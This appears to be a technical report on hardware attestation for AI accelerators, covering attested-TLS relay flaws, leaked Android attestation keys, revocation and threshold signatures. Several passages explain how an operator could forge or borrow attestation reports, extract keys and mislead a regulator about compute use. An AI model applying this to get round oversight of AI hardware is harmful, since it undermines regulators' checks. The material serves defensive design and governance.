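Most of these depend on the machine's owner or cloud provider to vouch for it, so they don't help a regulator who suspects that owner. The register is more promising because several organisations control it. A regulator could keep a similar list of which GPU belongs with which processor, recorded during an inspection. The regulator could then spot a GPU report that came from another server. Checking the list would take almost no time, but somebody would have to update it whenever a technician swapped a part.

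### A genuine report for the wrong connection

A client can receive an accurate report from the right kind of machine and still be wrong about where its data is going. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally uses a certificate to show whose server the client has reached. Attested TLS uses an attestation report to show what software the server runs.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's version of attested TLS and a draft IETF standard. Both send an attestation report in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client checks the software but not the server's identity. An attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. One compromised TEE could therefore endanger every such connection, and TEE.fail gives an attacker a cheap way to compromise one.

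Also checking the server's identity would not fully solve the problem. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection during the handshake, when the two sides agree on keys. It uses an automated protocol-analysis tool to prove that all seven allow relay attacks, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. The attack doesn't require physical access, but it assumes that a temporary private key used for the connection has leaked or is predictable.

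The seven methods fail because the server sends its report before the keys that will protect the client's data exist, so the report can't cover them. The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake instead. This adds an exchange of messages, and the client has to wait for the result before sending anything sensitive. TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, enforces the wait by holding back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It works with unmodified applications.

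The flaw affected commercial products and is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity in its public record. An affected IETF draft was withdrawn in July 2026, and in September the company Privasys switched to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as WhatsApp's Private Processing.

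A regulator who only collects signed reports faces less risk from this than one who sends secrets to the chip, such as a licence code that unlocks it for another month. The operator could divert that code to a different machine.

### Who counts as an attacker

Intel and AMD say they never promised that their products would stop interposers. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said such attacks were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the DDR5 attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel advises customers to find out how well a machine's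 owner protects it physically.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", whose staff can open the servers. They also mention tampering during delivery and law enforcement agencies that compel a provider to give them access. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server if its attestation passes. One of these, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month, and they showed that a dishonest operator could profit undetected at other users' expense.

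The companies published this limitation years before the attacks, which supports their defense, but the researchers make the stronger argument about how the products are sold. A customer who has to rely on the provider's locks and staff is still trusting the provider. NVIDIA's position makes this problem worse, because it relies on the processor makers to stop interposers on the main memory, and they say they don't offer that protection.

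The dispute also affects how risks appear in public records. The attested TLS flaw has a high severity score, while TEE.fail has no CVE and therefore no score. A government that compared processors by their listed vulnerabilities would miss TEE.fail, the attack most useful to a dishonest operator.

### What better key storage would have prevented

WireTap and TEE.fail could not have stolen Intel's attestation keys if Intel's processors had kept both the keys and the signing calculation on the chip. Sakurai explains that SGX and TDX keep these keys in main memory, where an interposer can get at them. TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, which the firmware derives from secrets in the chip.

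The improvement would have applied only to attestation keys. Customers' programs also keep secrets, such as the OpenSSL keys on AMD, in main memory. Chuang and colleagues read a private key of one computer in the Secret Network blockchain from SGX-protected memory, and that key let them obtain the network's master key.

Keeping a secret on the chip doesn't guarantee its safety either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors through a flaw in the circuit that controls access to the chip's fuses. AMD derives the attestation key from this secret and the firmware version, much as NVIDIA does with k = KDF(s, m). Someone who knows the secret can therefore calculate the key for any version, including one that fixes the flaw. Better access control would have prevented this failure of key storage.

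DDRop and Mior would have worked even if nobody could extract a key, because the attacker corrupts what the hardware reports about itself before a genuine key signs it. Better key storage wouldn't fix attested TLS either, because the report is genuine but the connection goes to the wrong place. Safer key storage in Intel's processors would have blocked the route TEE.fail took to borrow a GPU report, but an attacker could presumably use DDRop to get a false processor report and then borrow a GPU report in the same way.

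If a regulator could require only one change to server processors, memory protection that detects replayed data and encrypts repeated values differently each time would probably be more useful than safer key storage. It should stop all four interposer attacks, while safer storage would stop only the thefts of attestation keys. But it would require new processors, so the servers already in data centres would stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

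## Recovering from leaked keys: Android's move to replaceable attestation keys

TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from a fully patched server. After such a theft, verifiers have to stop accepting the stolen key, and honest owners of affected machines need a way to get a new one. Makers of AI chips have little public experience with either. Google has much more, because Android phones have signed attestation reports for about a decade and some of their keys have leaked.

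### One key for 100,000 phones

Before allowing a large transfer, a bank might want evidence that the customer's phone runs unaltered software. The bank's server sends the phone a nonce, and the phone's secure hardware returns a signed statement about how the phone started up, including whether it loaded an approved operating system.

For years, phones shared the keys that signed these statements. Manufacturers had to install a batch key from Google on every device they shipped with Android 8.0 or later (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Sharing protected users' privacy. If each phone had its own key, any two apps could compare the certificates they received and discover that they had the same customer. The compatibility rules in the Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* therefore require a large group of phones to share each key.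 Manufacturers can comply by using one key for every 100,000 phones of the same model.

Sharing a key also means that a leak from one phone affects every phone in the batch. If each phone had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking its key in a given year, a batch of 100,000 would have roughly a 10% chance of losing the shared key that year. Google would then have to revoke the whole batch. The Android Open Source Project's *Security-Related HALs* describes this as a significant disadvantage of the old system, along with the need for manufacturers to handle secret keys safely.

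### How the keys leaked

An Android keybox is a file that holds an attestation key and its certificates. Many manufacturers encrypt each copy so that only one phone's secure hardware can open it. But *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, explains that the software for testing new phones can also accept unencrypted keyboxes. If a manufacturer or supplier puts an unencrypted keybox on phones for sale, anyone who gets access to the phone's files can copy the key. Google forbids selling phones with unencrypted keyboxes, but it can't fully automate the check and relies partly on audits and manufacturers' own declarations.

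Thieves could therefore get the keys without lasers or ion beams. The same kind of mistake is possible wherever private keys exist outside the chip before sale, as NVIDIA's apparently do.

An owner who has replaced a phone's operating system can load a leaked key, intercept the bank's request and sign a statement that the phone runs approved software. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the certificates lead to Google's root key, so the bank can't distinguish the altered phone from an unaltered one in the same batch.

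A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, thinks leaked keys do surprisingly little harm to most services. Criminals who want to defraud many people would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys, and phishing is cheaper. The keys are most useful to someone who controls the device and can limit how often each key appears, which could be a hobbyist with an altered phone or the operator of a data center full of accelerators.

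### How long a stolen key keeps working

In 2019, Google replaced an inflexible revocation system with a single public list. Each entry contains a certificate's serial number and marks the key as revoked (permanent) or suspended (temporary). It can also give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Verifiers download the list and reject any report whose certificate chain includes a listed certificate.

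Google has to learn of a leak before it can revoke the key. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* mentions three ways this happens: analysis of attestation data, keys that turn up on social media or other public sites, and reports from security researchers. Google typically revokes a key within several days of discovering a leak. It may wait longer if revocation would affect many phones, or if it can securely give those phones new keys first.

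A verifier accepts forged reports for a total time of

T = t<sub>notice</sub> + t<sub>revoke</sub> + t<sub>refresh</sub>

where the three terms are the time until somebody notices the misuse, the time Google takes to revoke the key, and the time until the verifier downloads the new list. Suppose a thief uses a key for 60 days before anybody notices, Google revokes it five days later and the bank downloads the list daily. The bank accepts forged reports for up to 66 days, and for 60 of those Google doesn't know there is a problem.

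Little good evidence exists about how long it takes to detect a leaked key. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys sold on the black market commonly last from days to a couple of weeks. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that the company spots misused keys two months earlier on average, but Licel sells the detection service. Both figures could be right, because a key that one fraudster uses carefully may escape the attention that a key sold to many buyers attracts.

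An AI operator would have no reason to publish a stolen key, and if it used each key on only one machine, the attestation data would contain no duplicates. Google's methods would probably miss the theft unless an insider told a researcher about it.

Once a maker knows that a key has leaked, it matters how its revocation list identifies that key. In October 2026, Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) described a theft higher up a certificate chain. A researcher had reported the compromise of private keys behind eight certificates of eMudhra, which issues website certificates. Google sent Chrome a list of the affected public keys, which blocked every certificate that used them, without a browser update or restart. Android's attestation list uses serial numbers, so Google has to list each certificate for a stolen key separately.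 A list for accelerators should probably identify the keys themselves, since a manufacturer could certify the same fused key more than once.

### What revocation does to honest owners

When Google revokes a batch key, every phone in the batch fails attestation, even if nobody has altered it, and its owner may lose access to payments and other services. Before Google introduced replaceable keys, the owner could not fix the phone without the manufacturer's help, according to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*.

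Something like this may have happened to owners of Google's Pixel phones. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from people with unmodified phones, mostly from the Pixel 4 series, that had lost their certification and could no longer make contactless payments. Resetting the phones didn't help. According to a support message, 17,000 users were affected and there was no fix. One customer reported being offered €95 off a new Pixel.

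The cause is uncertain. An adviser on Google's support forum said that Google had found severe security issues and revoked the phones' cryptographic trust, but forum advisers don't speak for the company. Google had also tightened its rules so that phones with Android 13 or later need a recent security update to get the highest rating, and the Pixel 4 no longer receives updates. The rule change doesn't fully explain the failures, because some older Pixels reportedly still pass.

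### Replaceable keys, step by step

Google's replacement for batch keys is remote key provisioning (RKP). The phone keeps one permanent secret and uses it to request temporary attestation certificates. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, and the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describe the process:

1. Each phone has a unique device secret, from which its secure hardware derives a key pair. The private key never leaves that hardware.
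2. In the factory, the manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google's server.
3. When the buyer connects the phone to the internet, the secure hardware generates new key pairs for attestation.
4. The server sends a fresh challenge. The phone returns the challenge and the new public keys in a request signed with a key that traces back to the device secret.
5. The server checks the request against the public key from the factory, then signs certificates for the new attestation keys.
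6. The phone stores the certificates and gives each app a different attestation key.
7. The phone repeats steps 3 to 6 when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

A manufacturer can also certify its phones' public keys itself instead of uploading each one. Google then requires an audit of the factory's physical security, key storage and incident response plans.

The certificates generally last up to two months. If Google discovers a flaw in a phone's software, Google's server can refuse to issue the phone new certificates until the owner installs a fix. An honest owner can then recover without sending the phone for repair.

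RKP protects privacy without shared keys. Each app gets a different key, so apps can't compare keys to track a phone. Google also separates its servers so that the one that identifies the phone doesn't see the attestation keys. As a result, Google can't trace a misused attestation key to the phone that requested it. A regulator of AI chips would want to trace misused keys to specific chips, so it could leave out this separation.

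The rollout took longer than Google planned:

| Android version or date | Change |
|---|---|
| Android 12 | Manufacturers can choose RKP |
| Android 13 | Google's original deadline for making RKP mandatory |
| Android 14 | Google can update the RKP software separately from the rest of the system |
| Android 15 | RKP is still optional |
| Android 16 | RKP is the only method for phones that launch with this version |
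| February 2026 | Google starts issuing RKP certificates under a new root key |
| 10 April 2026 | RKP phones use only the new root |

The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning* describes the Android 14 change. A-SIT Plus says remote key provisioning (RKP) is mandatory from Android 15, but Google says it is optional in that version.

Replacing the root key also required work from verifiers. Google advises them not to download trusted roots automatically, because that creates security risks, so each had to add the new root through a formal process. Bayton warns that any verifier that missed the April deadline now rejects most modern Android phones. Phones with factory keys can't switch to the new root, so verifiers need to keep the old one for as long as they accept those phones. A thief with an unrevoked factory key can therefore still forge attestations that these verifiers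 accept. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for high-security services to require RKP.

### If the device secret leaks

Google states that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older system. Remote Key Provisioning (RKP) prevents keybox leaks because nobody handles a private key outside the phone. It would not protect against someone extracting the device secret from the hardware, as researchers have done with other chips.

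The phone uses the device secret to derive every key that signs its requests. In the fuller version of the design, only read-only start-up code can use the root key, and each stage of start-up derives a key for the next. As on the H100, an update that fixes leaky firmware also replaces the leaked key. But a thief with the device secret can calculate the new key, answer the server's challenge, claim to have installed the update and collect new certificates every two months.

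In the simplest version of RKP, a single key in the phone's TEE signs the requests. A flaw in the TEE could leak that key, and updating the phone's software might not replace it.

Renewal still gives the maker some control. The thief must keep contacting the server, which can count each device's requests and refuse a device that makes too many. Google says it can revoke a single device. A thief who copied an H100's identity key would have an easier time, because that key can certify new attestation keys offline. If NVIDIA's server issued the certificates instead, the company would have a record of each renewal, but the record would look normal if the operator kept the original GPU from making its own requests.

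### What a GPU verifier can revoke

GPUs already avoid the batch problem:

| | Android factory key | Android RKP | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that share a key | Often 100,000 or more | One | One |
| Who certifies the attestation key | Google, before sale | Google's server, every two months or so | The GPU's own identity key |
| Smallest group the maker can revoke | The batch | One phone | One GPU |
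| Replacement after a leak | Repair by the manufacturer | New certificates, if the device secret is safe | New attestation key after a firmware update, but no new identity key |

Because the H100's identity key is in fuses, an honest owner whose GPU had its certificate revoked would probably need new hardware. That could make the manufacturer of an expensive accelerator reluctant to revoke a certificate on suspicion alone. The decision would be even harder after an attack that worked on every GPU of one model, because NVIDIA would have to either disqualify them all or accept reports that anyone might have forged.

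A verifier can reduce its exposure to keys leaked from other devices by pinning, which means recording a particular device's key and then accepting only that key. The *attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, which makes an alternative Android system, recommends pinning as much more secure than accepting any key certified under a common root. An inspector could record each accelerator's key at delivery. A key stolen from a GPU in another country would then be useless, although a copy of the recorded key would still work.

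### Data centres without a connection

Air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, are less of a problem if the verifier is a regulator in an office elsewhere. The regulator can download the latest revocation list, and only the nonces and signed reports have to cross the gap.

A verifier inside the data centre, such as a device that checks other accelerators before letting them join a training run, is in a weaker position because its list of revoked keys is only as current as its last update. The operator has a strong incentive to delay an update that lists a stolen key. To limit the delay, the verifier could stop accepting reports once its list was, say, 30 days old. The list would need a signature and a date, and the verifier would need a clock that the operator couldn't turn back.

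Short-lived certificates are safer than revocation lists when updates fail to arrive, because the old certificate expires, whereas a stolen key keeps working until the accelerators' verifiers receive a list that revokes it. With two-month certificates, 10,000 accelerators would need about 167 renewals a day. Inspectors could handle these in bulk by carrying requests out and certificates in on a storage drive. Each request has to include a challenge from the server, so inspectors could deliver the next round's challenges with the current certificates. If a visit were late, compliant accelerators would also be stopped.

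### Changing the signature algorithm

Sometimes the keys are safe but the signature algorithm turns out to be weak. HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that should resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The company's AI model had found the attack while working with one researcher. HAWK's designers withdrew the algorithm the next day. Nobody had deployed it, but a chip maker that had built it into hardware would have needed a way to replace it.

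Whether a chip can switch algorithms depends on what its fuses hold. If they hold a random secret, new firmware can derive a key for a different algorithm from it, provided the chip has enough memory and computing power. Attackers who break the old algorithm can calculate the old private key but not the secret, because the derivation is one-way. If the fuses hold a finished private key, as NVIDIA's description suggests, the firmware could derive the new key from that one. But anyone who broke the old algorithm could calculate the old private key from its public key, then derive the new one too.

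The new public key also needs a certificate. The old key can be used to sign the new one only while the old algorithm is secure, because after that a forger could fake the signature. A maker can avoid this deadline by registering, in the factory, public keys for two algorithms. Firmware updates can't change start-up code in read-only memory, so a chip whose start-up code checks signatures with a broken algorithm might accept forged firmware.

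Android is now making such a change. RKP's specification uses ECDSA on the P-256 curve for attestation keys. *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn’t playing around with security* (Simons, 2026) reports that from March 2027 Chrome will show full-page warnings for websites whose certificates depend on a P-256 authority key, a plan announced after the US government raised an alarm about digital security. Android's new attestation root uses a larger curve, P-384, and Google plans another root for ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* says Android 17 begins moving attestation certificates to ML-DSA, and describes fitting its larger keys into a phone's limited secure memory as a major engineering achievement. Phones with factory keys can't rotate them, so verifiers that accept those phones will have to keep accepting the old algorithms.

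## Signing with several key holders: threshold signatures and what they can vouch for

Revocation and short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key. Another approach is to split the key so that a thief needs several pieces to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split secrets like this in 1979, and newer protocols let the holders of the pieces sign a message without reassembling the key. An accelerator's signing key could be split this way too, but the benefit depends on who the holders are and what each of them can check.

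### Splitting a secret

Suppose the secret is the number 5 and there are three holders. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(z) = 5 + 3z mod 17

The arithmetic wraps around at 17. The dealer gives each holder one point on the line, called a share. The shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. The secret is f(0), where the line crosses the vertical axis.

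Any two points determine a line, so any two holders can combine their shares to find the secret. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope produces a share of 8 at z = 1, so holder 1 can't rule out any of them.

To recover the secret, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by weights that depend only on which holders take part. Holder 1's weight is 3 / (3 − 1) = 3/2, which is 10 in this arithmetic because 2 × 10 = 20 = 3 mod 17. Holder 3's weight is 1 / (1 − 3) = −1/2, which is 8. The result is

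10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192 = 5 mod 17

A curve with more coefficients raises the number of shares needed. Real keys use numbers about 256 bits long.

### A key that never exists whole

The dealer knows the whole secret and could keep a copy, which is the same worry as with a factory that generates private keys outside the chip. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each party makes up its own random line and sends every other party one point on it. Each party then adds up the points it has received, including its own:

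| Party | Its random line | Value for party 1 | Value for party 2 | Value for party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 4z | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 + 9z | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 + 7z | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Sum (the party's share) | 5 + 3z | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The shares are the same as before, but no party knows the secret. The secret is 6 + 13 + 3 = 22 ≡ 5 (mod 17), and each party knows only its own term.

A dishonest party could send values that don't lie on one line. To prevent this, each party also publishes the result of multiplying each of its coefficients by a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a coefficient from the result. Party 2 can check the 14 it got from party 1 by confirming that 14G = 6G + 2 × 4G, without learning the 6 or the 4.

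### From shares to one signature

In a 2-of-3 threshold signature scheme, any two of the three share holders can together make a single signature, but no holder can make it alone. One of the best-known protocols is FROST, specified for the Internet Research Task Force in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024).

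FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are simpler than ECDSA. With a private key d, a public key P = dG and a fresh one-time number k, the signer computes

R = kG
e = H(R, P, message)
s = k + e d

The signature is (R, s), and the verifier checks that sG = R + eP. The private numbers only get added together, so several holders can each compute part of s. In FROST they do it like this:

1. Each holder i picks two random one-time numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and sends the commitments aᵢG and bᵢG to a coordinator.
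2. The coordinator chooses the signers and sends each of them the message and everyone's commitments.
3. Each signer computes a binding factor ρᵢ for every signer by hashing the public key, the message, all the commitments and that signer's number. From these, each signer can calculate the group's R and e.
4. Each signer computes a partial signature, sᵢ = aᵢ + ρᵢbᵢ + e wᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is its share and wᵢ its weight. It then deletes aᵢ and bᵢ.
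5. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the result.

Here is the calculation for holders 1 and 3 with the shares from above, supposing that the hash gives e = 2:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share and weight | 8 and 10 | 14 and 8 |
| One-time numbers a and b | 2 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
| Binding factor ρ | 12 | 4 |
| a + ρb mod 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Partial signature mod 17 | 4 + 2 × 10 × 8 = 11 | 6 + 2 × 8 × 14 = 9 |

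The partial signatures add up to 20, which is 3 mod 17. A single signer with the whole key and a one-time number of 4 + 6 = 10 would get the same result, since 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 ≡ 3 (mod 17). The verifier sees an ordinary signature and can't tell that several holders made it. The coordinator learns no secrets, so the operator's own computer could act as coordinator.

### Why FROST needs binding factors

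Older Schnorr threshold schemes had no binding factors, and a dishonest holder could use parallel signing sessions to forge a signature. Suppose the honest holder uses a plain one-time number in each session. Its answers in two sessions are k₁ + e₁wd and k₂ + e₂wd, which add up to

(k₁ + k₂) + (e₁ + e₂) wd

That sum is a valid partial signature on any message whose hash equals e₁ + e₂. The dishonest holder can vary each e by changing its own commitment after seeing the honest holder's. With enough sessions open at once, it can find values of e that add up to the hash for a message the honest holder never saw. In FROST, changing any commitment also changes the binding factors, and therefore the honest holder's one-time number, so the sum is no longer a valid partial signature on that message.

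This matters for attestation because an operator can ask for as many reports as it likes, all at the same time.

FROST also forbids calculating the one-time number from the key and the message, which many signing programs do in case the random number generator is bad. If an honest holder did this, a dishonest holder could request signatures on the same message twice with different commitments, and the repeated one-time number would reveal the honest holder's share. Connolly and colleagues therefore have each holder mix 32 fresh random bytes with its share to produce each one-time number.

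### Why ECDSA is harder to split

Much existing security hardware signs with ECDSA, including Android's attestation keys. Its formula, s = (h + r d) / k, multiplies one secret number by the inverse of another. Suppose two holders have split 1/k into u₁ + u₂ and the key d into d₁ + d₂. They need the product

(u₁ + u₂)(d₁ + d₂) = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + u₁d₂ + u₂d₁

Holder 1 can compute u₁d₁ and holder 2 can compute u₂d₂. But u₁d₂ and u₂d₁ each multiply a secret from one holder by a secret from the other, and neither holder may reveal its secret. Threshold ECDSA protocols handle these products with extra steps, such as encryption that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. Those steps add messages, computation and opportunities for mistakes.

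The holders also have to compute 1/k without anyone learning k. A common method is the masking trick from Infineon's chips, using a random number m split among the holders. They reveal the product mk, so m has to be as long as k.

FROST has a version for P-256, the elliptic curve that Android's keys use, but it produces Schnorr signatures, which an ECDSA verifier would reject. A chip that outputs only finished ECDSA signatures can't join a threshold protocol, because the other holders need partial signatures from it. To let it join, its maker would have to change the firmware, and possibly the circuits.

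### Joint signing by security chips

TPMs are closer to ready, because version 2.0 has separate commands for making a commitment and for completing a Schnorr-type signature. The difficulty is coordinating them. If 100 TPMs each send a commitment to all the others, that takes 9,900 messages, and one offline machine can delay all the others.

*PiTPM* (Abdulsalam and Hedabou, 2026) uses a central aggregator to remove this exchange. Each TPM derives its one-time numbers from a secret seed, and the aggregator holds a copy of every seed, so it can calculate the joint commitment alone. The TPMs then sign without communicating with each other. Signing took 89.4 milliseconds with two signers and 108.8 with 100. The paper reports that signing with 100 signers is 15 to 18 times faster than in interactive schemes. The scheme is intended for digital wallets, not attestation.

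The speed comes at a high price in security. Abdulsalam and Hedabou state that if the seeds leak, signatures remain unforgeable because the private keys are still inside the TPMs. Their own equations contradict this. A published signature satisfies s = k + e d, and anyone with the seeds can calculate k, so

d = (s − k) / e

In the example above, (3 − 10) / 2 = 5 mod 17, which is the whole group's private key. To compute it, a thief needs only the aggregator's seeds and one published signature, without access to a TPM. The paper suggests running the aggregator inside a TPM or a TEE such as Intel SGX, or spreading it over several parties. If it ran in SGX, an attack like WireTap might expose every seed.

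The threshold version has another flaw. For a threshold of t, it is meant to be secure against t dishonest holders, but its polynomials have only t coefficients, so any t holders could pool their shares and calculate the key.

### NIST's threshold call

Mistakes like these are a good reason for public review, which NIST, the US standards agency, is organising. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), published in January, requires threshold versions of NIST's own signature algorithms to produce signatures that ordinary verification software accepts. It also requires teams to prove their schemes secure against holders who actively cheat. Compatible signatures would suit accelerators well, since verifiers wouldn't need to change anything.

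By mid-October 2026, teams had presented previews in three rounds, with 26, 10 and 24 written proposals. NIST lists FROST, several versions of threshold ECDSA and three proposals for splitting ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard that Android is adopting. Another proposal, Kettle, splits keys for HAWK, but its current text dates from September, after HAWK's designers had withdrawn the algorithm. Splitting the key wouldn't fix HAWK's weakness, because an attacker who can calculate the private key from the public key doesn't need any shares.

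A standard is still some way off. NIST originally set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for full submissions and planned a first report for about 2027, but it has since said it would confirm the submission deadlines only after the third round of talks. The report may only recommend further work. By 2035, NIST also plans to disallow signatures that quantum computers could break, including ECDSA and its own Schnorr-type standard. FROST is vulnerable to the same attack. An accelerator maker that wants a split key to last would probably wait for threshold ML-DSA.

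### Where the key holders could be

For AI accelerators, designers could put the key holders inside one device, in several devices, or among the verifiers.

| Who signs together | What it protects against | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in one accelerator, each with a share of its key | Theft from one module, or a backdoor in one | An operator who attacks enough modules, or a false measurement |
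| Several devices, such as a GPU, a processor and a network card | Theft of one device's key, or a lie that another device can detect | An operator who controls them all |
| Several verifiers, who sign the verdict | Theft of one verifier's key, or one dishonest verifier | A forged report that looks genuine to every verifier |

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues (2017) split a key between several untrusted chips that sign together as one cryptographic device, to protect against insiders in the global supply chain who add malicious circuits. They measured less than 1% extra computation for signing and found that tolerance to backdoors rose exponentially with the number of chips. If each of three chips had an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor and a forger needed all three, the forger's chance would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

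There is no public evidence that any shipped accelerator splits its device identity key. The H100, for example, keeps the complete key in its fuses.

Splitting would also help less against an operator than against a supplier's backdoor, because the operator has all the modules in its building. If an attack costs $1 million to develop and $500 to repeat on each chip, the earlier formula, F + nc, gives a cost of $1,500 per accelerator for copying 1,000 unsplit keys. If each key is split between two modules of the same design, the operator develops one attack and performs it twice per accelerator, for $2,000. With two different designs that are equally hard to attack, the cost is $3,000, still far less than the price of an accelerator. Splitting would not change the economics much unless at least one necessary share were somewhere the operator can't reach.

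Verifiers can hold their shares outside the data centre. At present, one stolen key from NVIDIA's attestation service would be enough to forge its verdicts. If three organisations ran the checks separately and two had to sign each verdict, one stolen share would not be enough to forge one. The organisations could run FROST on ordinary servers without waiting for new accelerators. But a thief with a GPU's own key could still send all three the same forged report, and it would pass their checks.

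### Several ordinary signatures

A simpler option is a multi-signature, where the verifier accepts a statement only if several parties have signed it, each with its own complete key. (Cryptographers, including Abdulsalam and Hedabou, also use the word for schemes that merge these signatures into one.) This option needs no new chip, because a GPU, a server processor and a network card that can already sign reports would keep doing so, and the verifier would add a rule such as "accept only if all three reports pass".

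| | Threshold signature | Multi-signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier checks | One signature under one public key | Several signatures under several keys |
| New hardware or firmware | Usually, for the devices that sign | None, if the devices can already sign |
| Who signed | Hidden from the verifier | Visible |
| Different algorithms | No | Yes |
| Signing at different times | Difficult | Easy |

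The threshold signature's main advantages are that it is compact and that verifiers don't need to know how the group is organised. Compactness matters to cryptocurrency networks because thousands of computers store every signature. A regulator doesn't have to store signatures at that scale, and three ECDSA signatures on the P-256 curve take up about 192 bytes, far less than the certificates and measurements in a GPU report.

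Multi-signatures also show the regulator which devices signed. If forged reports turn up and all carry the network card's signature, investigators can start with that card. And if one device signs with ECDSA and another with ML-DSA, breaking one algorithm isn't enough to forge a report. For the devices in a data centre, multi-signatures look like the better choice. Threshold signatures make more sense where outsiders expect one public key, as with a verdict or a manufacturer's root key.

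### How much a quorum really helps

The argument for several signers rests on a calculation. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of compromising any one holder over some period, independently of the others. With a 2-of-3 rule, the thief succeeds by compromising exactly two holders or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the risk with a single key. Now add a 2% chance of a shared flaw, a weakness that compromises all the holders together:

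0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.027

The risk almost quadruples, and adding holders hardly reduces it:

| Rule | Risk if holders are independent | Risk with a 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 2.0% |

A designer who has three holders should therefore spend the next dollar on making them different, not on buying a fourth and fifth.

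The 2% is only an illustration, and the real figure could easily be higher. EUCLEAK affected a library that Infineon used in several generations of chips, so three Infineon chips in a quorum could all have had the same flaw. Buying from different makers helps only to a limited extent, because their chips can share weaknesses too. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD processors because both companies had chosen deterministic memory encryption. Signatures that look separate can also depend on the same key. Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX and TDX reports rely on the same Intel-signed program, so if a verifier asked an Intel server for both, an attacker could forge both signatures by stealing one key.

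Key holders can be subject to the same government, just as they can use the same design. An employee of the blockchain company Ritual argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that operators should expect compelled access wherever a state has jurisdiction over them. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell its customer. Such a letter doesn't by itself give the government a signing key, but three holders in one country are not independent if that country's government is the suspected attacker.

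In AI governance, the largest source of dependence between the holders is the operator. If all three holders are in its data centre, the 5% figures are close to meaningless, because the same engineers will attack each holder in turn until they have enough keys.

### Each signer needs its own evidence

Even perfectly secure keys don't help if the signers can't check whether the statement is true. Suppose a GPU did 10<sup>24</sup> operations but reports 10<sup>23</sup>. It signs that figure and sends it to a network card, a TPM and a server abroad, which sign it too. The regulator then receives a false figure with four valid signatures. If 5% of the GPU's reports are false, 5% of the figures the regulator receives will be false, however many co-signers there are.

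Connolly and colleagues recommend that FROST signers check what they sign to avoid becoming "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Their example is a web connection, where a signer might ask for the original messages before signing a hash of them. A co-signer of attestation reports should similarly receive the whole report, not just its hash. Reading the report only shows that it is well formed, so the co-signer also needs its own observation to find out whether the report is true.

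Several devices could provide evidence to check a GPU's report against. A network card can count the data that passes between GPUs, which is heavy during large training runs. A power meter can measure the electricity a GPU uses. A GPU that draws 700 watts at full load uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day, so a report that it was mostly idle would be suspect if the meter read 16 kilowatt-hours for that day. An inspector can confirm that a chip with a certain serial number is in a certain rack.

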